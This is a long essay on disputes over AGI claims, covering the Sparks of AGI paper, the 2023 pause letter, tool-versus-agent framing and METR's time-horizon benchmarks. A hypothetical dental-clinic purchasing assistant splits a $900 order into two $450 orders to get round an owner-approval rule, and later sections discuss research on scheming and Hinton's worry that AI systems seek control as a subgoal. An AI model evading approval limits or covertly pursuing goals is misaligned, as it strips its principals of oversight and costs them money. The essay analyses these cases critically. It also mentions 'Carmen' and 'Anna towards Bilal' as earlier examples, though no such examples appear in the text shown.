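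Critics also complained that the examples were hand-picked. Most of the paper shows GPT-4 succeeding, and readers often cannot tell how typical a success was. The researchers could answer that they reported failures throughout and devoted a section to the model's lack of planning. Whether this is enough depends on what a reader wants to know. One good drawing shows that GPT-4 can draw a unicorn, but not how often it will. A hospital needs to know how often a system is right, while someone worried about misuse may need to see only one success, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

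Microsoft also had a financial interest. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes, and OpenAI said the money would help it build AGI. The investment doesn't make the results false, but readers had to take a lot on trust from people whose employer stood to gain.

The last objection concerns the definition of intelligence. The 1994 statement appeared as an editorial in the Wall Street Journal during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class. The statement also presented differences in average IQ between racial groups as settled science. Bender and Hanna discussed the Sparks paper on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in April 2023. The notes to the episode, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, include the advice to "check the citations" and a link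 to the editorial.

In her encyclopedia article, Bender objects to the idea of intelligence itself, which she traces to race science and to the belief that a single number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. The group's list of abilities does not mention race, and GPT-4's drawings would be the same under any definition, but this only partly answers her, because the editorial's phrase "very general mental capability" comes close to that belief. The phrase also describes GPT-4 poorly. By Bubeck's account, the model could solve Olympiad-level maths problems and then make elementary mistakes in adding two numbers. The test results are easier to defend as a list of separate abilities than as evidence of one general capability.

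### Why the same paper caused alarm

The open letter that called for a pause in AI development, also published in March 2023, cited the Sparks paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Bender and Hanna criticized both in one episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The podcast describes the letter as heavy with "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats AI sellers' exaggerations.

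Safety advocates could find the paper worrying without believing that GPT-4 was already an AGI. Some were most worried by the list of things GPT-4 lacked, because if a system this able was missing only memory and planning, engineers might soon add them. Others thought that the paper contained little they had not expected, and that GPT-4 was still some way from AGI.

Bubeck was also worried. He told Microsoft Research that as a student he had expected a machine to play Go better than people by about 2020 and to master language perhaps twenty years later. Both had happened by the end of the 2010s, and then GPT-4 arrived. He wanted future systems to run their own experiments, perhaps by running code or using the internet, but said it was "not hard to imagine what could go wrong there".

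This kind of urgency comes from how fast AI abilities grow and what people connect them to. Objecting to the name "AGI" doesn't weaken it, but doubts about whether the tests were sound would.

The paper also lent support to stronger claims. Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. When Bender and Hanna read the essay aloud on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they found that the link supporting this claim led to the Sparks paper, which had described only an early and incomplete form of AGI.

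### Bender and Bubeck on one stage

Bender and Bubeck debated in person on 25 March 2025, at the Computer History Museum in California, about whether language models merely mimic their training data or really understand. Bubeck had left Microsoft for OpenAI by then.

Bender said that the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody can check while companies hide their training data. She argued that feeding a model text and getting text back tests only how closely the model fits its training data, even if the exchange looks like reasoning. Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and pointed to the rapid progress in mathematics. But he agreed that benchmarks cannot show understanding, which people have to judge by questioning a system at length.

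Bender and Bubeck were closer on some practical points. Bender said that any benchmark covers only part of a much wider world, and Bubeck partly agreed. Bubeck also disliked treating chatbots as people, and even the term "AI", because he thought the models were intelligent in a different way from humans. He considered AGI plausible, but Bender objected to people assuming that it must be coming.

Bender did not change her position. Bubeck may have changed his slightly, though not necessarily during the evening. In 2023 he had said that GPT-4 "really understands" what a unicorn is. That evening he called language models both parrot and spark, and said that the balance was shifting. This was a softer claim, even though the models had improved since 2023.

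In their closing remarks, Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where she considers it worse than nothing. Bubeck told people to try the tools and decide for themselves. Bender's advice depends on how capable the tools are, because a tool that worked reliably in a hospital would not be worse than nothing. But the relevant capability is accuracy in that hospital, and a debate about understanding in general provides little evidence of it.

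### The 2026 claim that general intelligence is here

On 2 February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a stronger claim than the "Sparks of AGI" paper. They wrote in a comment in Nature that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

Chen and colleagues began from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, they looked for breadth across subjects and depth within them, and sorted the evidence into three levels. The first level includes ordinary conversation. The second requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an Olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues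 say that the best current models reach the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

Chen and colleagues argue mainly that general intelligence does not require perfection, a body or goals of its own. A person can be intelligent without being perfect, so invented facts do not disqualify a model. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent. On goals, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question.

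Philosophers disagreed in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous table that stored an answer to every possible question. It could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they are built like us. Another commenter asked whether any performance would persuade him by itself, and he said no.

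Daniel Story criticises the definition because some human tasks involve controlling a body, so a system without one cannot do almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, but their definition takes humans as its standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, complains that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

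In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that Chen and colleagues confuse success at individual tasks with intelligence and have changed the historical meaning of AGI. He accepts that language models have found correct solutions to some open problems in mathematics, which is close to the demonstration Bubeck asked for in 2023. These solutions persuaded Marcus that the models could do more, but not that they were generally intelligent.

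Bender (2026) answered the comment eight days after it appeared, in a public lecture titled *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. She listed it among arguments that appropriate the experiences of disabled people to make AI seem human. She had made the same criticism of a 2021 essay by Agüera y Arcas that compared language models to Deafblind people. She says such an analogy likens people, because of their disability, to something plainly not human.

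Chen and colleagues could reply that they used Hawking only to show that intelligence does not depend on movement. The example is still weak, because Hawking had a body and pursued his own aims. Bender's complaint is about how people treat one another, so she would have no reason to withdraw it even if every test score in the comment were correct or the models improved.

Chen and colleagues also separate urgency from intelligence. They say growing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent, though it does not make a system more intelligent. Danks is concerned about systems that affect the world without a person in between, and someone could share that concern while rejecting Chen and colleagues' main claim.

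### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide that AGI arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman was predicting how history would remember the launch, and that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. He did not define the term, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

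Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and the rules by trying things out. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference of 37 percentage points comes from how the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, handles memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It also preserves Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that Astra can reuse earlier work. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter, compared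 with 35.2% with the Standard harness. In 2023 Bubeck had named memory as one of the two things that GPT-4 lacked.

Both scores are correct, but the lower one is the right one for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch story was wrong to compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with the tools OpenAI provides, which is what matters to someone assessing its dangers.

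ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. With the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation's staff had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, and they openly changed their minds when the best models did not behave as predicted.

They still declined to call Astra an AGI, as they had said when they released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which real-world situations often lack. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

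### Performance and the word "AGI"

People who accept these scores can still disagree about AGI, because they mean different things by it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some define it by benchmarks, and others by a system's inner workings or its effect on the economy. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a much harder standard to meet than the one Chen and colleagues use.

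| Whose standard | What AGI requires | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, 2023 | Reasoning on any topic and using tools, plus memory and learning | GPT-4 lacked the last two |
| Chen and colleagues | Doing almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | The models of early 2026 qualify |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | No official claim at Astra's launch |
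| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Not claimed for Astra |
| Marcus and Brundage | A list of ten criteria | Astra may meet one or two |

Some of these disagreements are about performance and could be settled by experiments, such as whether Astra can learn as efficiently in places without fixed rules and how often it fails at a day's ordinary work. But no score would answer Bender's and Maudlin's objections. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people disagree about AGI partly because they value different things, and that such disagreement is to be expected over the concept of a system that is supposed to match human intelligence.

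For AI safety, a model's performance matters more than what it is called. Häggström's argument for taking extinction seriously depends on machines having particular skills. A model that works out unfamiliar rules in fewer steps than most people is relevant to that argument, even if it has only done this in games so far.

The term "AGI" matters more to the ethics critics, because companies use it to attract money and to persuade schools and hospitals that one product can do everything. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as a goal, partly because discussion of it has produced controversy instead of shared aims. This proposal would make sense even if Astra's 99.9% held up everywhere, because a hospital would still have to ask what it wanted the system to do and how often the system did it correctly.

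## The 2023 pause letter and the dispute over tools and agents

In March 2023, the month the "Sparks of AGI" paper appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a halt to the training of larger models. The institute is a think tank that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The four women who had written the Stochastic Parrots paper replied within days, and the exchange made a disagreement among specialists public. The two sides disagreed about how capable AI was becoming and about whether calling a machine an agent lets the people who built it escape blame.

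### What the letter asked for and assumed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The letter also proposed longer-lasting measures, including AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm that AI causes.

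The letter relied on the Sparks paper for its view of current systems. It called the systems companies were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of civilisation. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, but the other three questions were about machines that did not yet exist.

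The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stated the institute's main assumption more openly. The institute was working on "the assumption that AGI is possible and sooner than many expected", but admitted this might be wrong. For readers who thought AGI was hype, it also argued that people could already do harm with existing models. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model meant for designing medicines could generate new biochemical weapons.

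That second argument is a good reason to regulate existing systems but a poor reason for the pause, which would have left all of them in use. A propagandist already using GPT-4 could have kept using it throughout the six months. The pause made sense only if the next models were likely to be much more dangerous, so the letter's main demand, unlike its proposals for watermarks and liability, depended on a claim about how fast capabilities were growing.

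Margaret Mitchell complained to Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training. This rule is workable but rough, since DeepMind had shown in 2022 that two models trained with the same amount of computation could differ greatly in performance.

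### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell had particular reason to object, because the letter's first footnote listed their paper among research on the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", although they had argued that language models had no such intelligence. In their 31 March reply (DAIR, 2023), they wrote that the letter's useful recommendations, such as watermarks, were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".

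They said the letter ignored three harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was reproducing oppression and polluting the supply of information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold them accountable for their products' outputs.

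The letter did address some of the ongoing harms, despite the claim that it addressed none. It mentioned propaganda and proposed watermarks, which the reply endorsed. The letter also objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is at least partly a worry about concentrated power. But the reply was right that the letter did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work the companies had taken.

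| | The pause letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems | Becoming competitive with humans at general tasks | Automated systems whose abilities the letter inflates |
| Future systems | Possibly minds that outsmart and replace us | A fantasy of utopia or apocalypse |
| Where harm comes from | A race to build systems that nobody can reliably control | The acts of people and companies that build and deploy systems |
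| What to do first | Stop training larger models and write safety rules | Force companies to be transparent and accountable |
| Who should decide | Not unelected technology leaders | Not academics who depend on Silicon Valley either, but the people AI affects most |

The demands in the reply would be sensible even if GPT-4 were as capable as the letter implied, since a company can exploit its workers however capable its models are. But the reply's ranking of dangers depends on its claim that "powerful digital minds" are imaginary. If they are, ignoring them does no harm. The reply offered little evidence for that claim beyond the 2021 paper, which was about models that could do much less than GPT-4.

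Instead, the reply attributed the concern to longtermism, the view that today's decisions should give great weight to what happens to the enormous number of people who may live in the distant future. That explanation fits some of the letter's supporters better than others. Bengio, who signed the letter and whom the institute had consulted while writing it, said in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written. He thought distant risks should count for less the more uncertain they were, and that harm to people alive today was much more tangible.

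### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

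According to the statement's short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement left out almost everything that had provoked the dispute in March. It contained no claim about GPT-4, no timeline and no request to stop anything. Both a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% and the head of a company training the next model could sign it.

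The signatures therefore show that many experts took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed about capability or what to do. The executives' names also gave the critics a new argument. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that talk of existential risk can help AI companies recruit staff, attract investors and shape regulation in their favour, because it implies that their products will be extremely powerful. This is a reason to be suspicious of the executives, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true, and it applies less easily to academics with no product to sell.

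The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, tried to avoid choosing between present and future dangers. He listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and said the world also needed to confront the possibility of extinction. The statement didn't cover how to divide money or attention between the two kinds of risk, which the two sides had been arguing about.

### Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind

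Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. In early May 2023 Hinton announced he was leaving Google. Fortune (2023) quotes an interview in which he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

One of Geoffrey Hinton's reasons was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports on an event where he told this anecdote. His other reason, which he gave in a lecture in Cambridge, was about how machines share what they learn.

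Copies of a digital model with identical weights can run on many computers. Each copy reads different data and works out how its weights should change. The developers average these changes and apply them to every copy, so each benefits from what all of them have read. People, by contrast, have to put their knowledge into sentences, which the listener has to learn from. Bengio puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second, so passing on one gigabyte would take about six and a half years of non-stop talking. The abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation".

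This argument is stronger than the joke, but engineers had been averaging weight changes across machines for years. The new part was how well the resulting models performed. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* accordingly gives both the rapid advances in language models and the advantages of digital copying as Hinton's reasons.

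Fast learning alone does not make a machine dangerous. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports Hinton's further worry that someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. Gaining control helps with almost any goal, so he expected a capable system to adopt it as a subgoal. He had no solution, and thought it naive to expect competing companies or countries to stop. Carmen, in the invented example, put present harms first because nobody knew how to control advanced AI. Hinton took the same problem as a reason to work on safety, and in October he advised students to do so.

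Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who shared the stage with Hinton when he told the story about the joke, was less alarmed. She called his warnings about extinction "an interesting thought experiment", so the progress that convinced him had evidently not convinced her. Her own anxiety began in 2018, when she learned how the company Cambridge Analytica had targeted Facebook users with political messages.

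Bengio's account, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is more useful for understanding what drives priorities, because he describes what he believed before and after his own changed. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI and understood the argument. But he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so he continued his research and felt good about it.

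When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language and how often it appeared to reason. GPT-4 was then better at the kind of deliberate reasoning he had spent years trying to build into neural networks, and he thought this probably came mostly from more computation and better or more data. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He said he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier.

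Bengio already knew the argument in 2019 but acted on it only when the date moved closer, so a belief about capability seems to have changed his priorities, much as new evidence would move Anna towards Bilal. This is his own recollection, and he warns that his thinking is probably biased too. He also mentions other influences, including his young grandchild and the discovery that people could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He had worked on discrimination and AI ethics guidelines for years, and he continued to call for regulation of present harms.

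Bengio and Hinton have kept to their new views. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that they supported the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio has also proposed a kind of AI that is not an agent.

### The argument for the tool framing

The reply to the pause letter contained a second objection, separate from the one about hype. Describing AI systems as minds, it said, "misattributes agency", because accountability belongs to the builders and not to what they build. Gebru had made a similar point a year earlier, in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She said that people humanised language models in a way that let companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Written out in full, the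 argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems do not act. People and companies act when they build, sell and use them.
2. When someone says that a machine acted, the sentence leaves out those people and companies.
3. It is harder to hold people to account when nobody mentions them.
4. So talk of machines as agents weakens accountability.

The critics object to headlines such as "Algorithm denies benefits to thousands," which leave out the official who chose the program and decided that nobody would review its output.

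The first premise is philosophical, and the argument doesn't need it, because it would be wrong to forget the official even if a machine did act in some sense. The second and third premises are about how readers respond to words, which researchers can test. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) mentions a survey in which people tended to hold developers, rather than the robots, morally responsible for what fictional AI robots did. This is only weak evidence against the third premise, since people may answer a direct question about blame correctly and still forget the developer when they read a headline.

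### The argument for the agent framing

The opposing argument starts with how to predict what an AI system will do. Developers of modern AI systems often specify a goal or a measure of success and leave the system to find a method. When they do, their instructions are a poor guide to its behavior, and it is often more useful to ask what would achieve the goal.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a social network's recommendation system that learns by trial and error to keep people engaged over a long period. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users want, even if no engineer intended this, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged. People can see this danger in advance if they describe the system as pursuing engagement, but they might not look for it if they think of the system as carrying out instructions.

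A prediction of this kind doesn't excuse anybody. A man who knows that his dog steals food, and leaves it alone in a butcher's shop anyway, is more to blame because he knew. The agent framing requires only that the system's behaviour fits a goal closely enough for the goal to be a useful guide to what the system will do, not that the system is conscious or has wants like ours.

Chan and colleagues published their paper at the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where many AI ethics researchers present their work. They don't ask whether a system is an agent or a tool. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases with four characteristics:

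- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or that concern a distant future.

A system that reviews the research on a subject from one instruction has more agency than a search engine, whose user still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. On this account, a factory robot is not an agent even if it runs for months without an operator, because it affects only the product it was built to make.

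They agree with the critics that humanising AI can mystify it and hide the people whose labour it depends on. But they conclude that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are handing over their own. They compare AI developers and companies to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though most people would say that the employee acted.

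This answers the first premise of the tool argument well, but not the other two. Chan and colleagues define agency in a way that doesn't imply moral responsibility, and a careful reader will keep the two separate. The critics are worried about readers who will confuse them, and about companies that would prefer that confusion.

### A purchasing assistant that breaks a rule

Suppose a dental clinic pays a software company for a purchasing assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant's instructions include the clinic's rule that the owner must approve any order above $500. The office manager asks it for forty boxes of gloves by Friday. The gloves cost $900, and the owner is on holiday. The assistant places two $450 orders with the same supplier, and the owner comes home to a bill she would have refused to approve.

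Someone using the tool framing would say the software company sold a program that checked each order separately, and the clinic used it to buy gloves without the owner's approval. In agent language, the assistant was trying to get the gloves by Friday and split the order to avoid the approval rule.

Legal details vary between countries and contracts, but the software cannot pay whether it is described as a tool or an agent. If it is described as a tool, the clinic would normally owe the supplier $900 because it gave the program access to its account. The clinic might recover the money from the software company if the company had promised that the spending limit would work. The same two parties are liable if the software is described as an agent, but the comparison with employers also raises the question of whether the company knew, or should have known, that assistants like this one get around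 limits. If so, the agent description makes the company's position worse.

The descriptions differ more in what they lead people to expect. Someone who thinks the problem is a faulty check may fix it by adding up each day's orders. Someone who thinks the system is pursuing a goal will wonder whether it might next split an order across two days or use a colleague's account. A careful defender of the tool framing could make the same prediction by saying that the company trained the model to complete purchases, so it is likely to produce whatever completes them. This explanation is longer, but it still mentions the company's role.

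The four characteristics also help identify a remedy. The assistant had a goal but no fixed method, it placed orders directly, and the two orders made sense only as parts of one plan. If it could only fill a basket for the owner to approve, its impact would be less direct, and she would see both orders before paying for either.

But the critics' worry is also realistic. The software company might write to the clinic that "the assistant acted autonomously". A court would probably not be persuaded, but the owner, with $900 at stake and no lawyer, might accept that explanation.

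### What better wording can and cannot do

In their January 2026 essay, Bender and Inie propose a way of writing that would rule out the company's excuse. They object to verbs such as "think" and "understand", which suggest that a system has a mind, and to "told" and "lied", which suggest that it means to communicate. They also object to sentences that make the system the actor, such as "AI systems need more and more power every year". The last example is a good one, because the electricity use results from companies' decisions to build and run larger systems.

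Bender and Inie quote an early version of this complaint from Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who named part of his program "UNDERSTAND" might fool many people, most prominently himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

Bender and Inie recommend saying who uses a system and for what, and describing a model as "good for" something rather than "good at" it. This works well for a transcription program or a translation tool, but less well for the glove orders. Nobody was using the assistant to evade the clinic's rule, so a vocabulary based on people's purposes has no obvious way to describe what it did. Saying that the system output two orders of $450 is accurate, but it does not explain why there were two or warn anyone that it could happen again.

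The evidence they cite is also narrower than their claim. Some research has found that people associate the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than terms such as "decision support systems". This supports the view that labels can make a product seem better than it is, but it doesn't show that agent language makes people blame companies less, as the tool argument requires. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of readers the same story about the clinic in different words and asking them who should pay.

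Until someone runs that test on a reasonable scale, it seems sensible to follow the critics' advice wherever doing so has no drawback. For example, a writer can describe the goal a system appears to pursue and, in the same sentence, name the company that trained it to do so.

### Chimpanzees and the evidence for scheming

A different weakness of the agent framing is that people can see goals where there are none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines research on whether AI systems are developing a capacity for "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote the paper, so this criticism comes from within AI safety.

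They compare the research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. One of the best-known subjects was a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Herbert Terrace, who led Nim's project, at first believed that Nim was forming sentences in sign language. After studying the video recordings, he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts, often by copying their signs.

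The assistant's split order shows how easily the same mistake could happen with AI. The order looks like a scheme to deceive the owner, and it may be one. But the model may instead have learned from its training text that offices often divide purchases to stay under a limit. Or the software may have rejected a $900 order, and the model may then have produced smaller ones until something went through.

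Researchers could try to separate these explanations by running the task hundreds of times with small changes. In some runs, they might tell the assistant that the owner reads every order, or offer it a supplier whose gloves cost $480. If it split orders only when it had information that nobody was watching, concealment would become more plausible. If it split them just as often when the owner was watching, habit or trial and error would look more likely. A single transcript in which the model writes that it wants to avoid the owner wouldn't be enough to decide between these explanations.

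Researchers who study scheming have some good replies. An AI laboratory can repeat an experiment as often as it likes with one detail changed, and can examine the model's internal activity, whereas Terrace could not rerun Nim's childhood. The comparison with apes may understate what the field can learn, although researchers also have less excuse for relying on anecdotes. They can add that early examples are useful as warnings even if they don't show how common a behaviour is. The assistant's behaviour also matters even if it did not intend to deceive the owner, because she still has to pay for the gloves.

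How much evidence is enough also depends on what the evidence is for. In 2023, Bengio recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Summerfield and colleagues want scientists to show Fermi's kind of caution in their claims. A government could accept all of their criticisms and still follow Szilard when deciding what to prepare for.

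## METR's time horizons and the trust placed in benchmarks and trends

The pause letter depended on a claim about how fast AI was improving, but in 2023 nobody had a good way to measure that speed. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed rating AI models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors searching METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down. Some people have said the chart is holding up the global stock market.

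METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023. Most of its money comes from private philanthropies, and the big AI companies give it computing credits but no cash. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore comes from the safety side, though METR has also published many of the reasons to distrust it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks from those fields. The tasks take from about a second to more than 20 hours. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is less sensitive to one slow worker than an ordinary average is. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

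An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a curve, which METR (2026) explained in a March post on its modelling choices. Slightly rearranged, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to fit that model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and β roughly 0.6. With these values, the formula predicts an 80% chance of success on a 72-minute task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task.

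A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

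| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

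The first four values come from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake on 3 March. Its curve-fitting software had wrongly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length, so the mistake lengthened the horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The March post also reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed the data as if the model had passed them all, its time horizon surprisingly fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could drop more steeply without those failures on short tasks.

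In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a time horizon of about 16 hours. Since then, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Benchmarks usually become saturated like this, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them and researchers can no longer tell how good those models are.

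### How long until a working month

In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The three estimates cover largely the same models but start in different years.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A working month, about 167 hours, is about 31 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about five times before a model could manage a month's work.

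| Start of the trend | Days per doubling | Time needed | A working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 | About 440 days | Early February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 | About 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 | About 970 days | July 2028 |

The choice of start date changes the forecast by more than 17 months, and there are reasonable arguments for each choice. One reason to prefer the recent trend is that developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, so the older data describe a different way of making progress. But a new training method may bring a burst of improvement that doesn't last, which favors the long trend.

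The starting value is uncertain too. The middle trend reaches a horizon of one working month in January 2028 if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, and in April 2027 if it was at the top.

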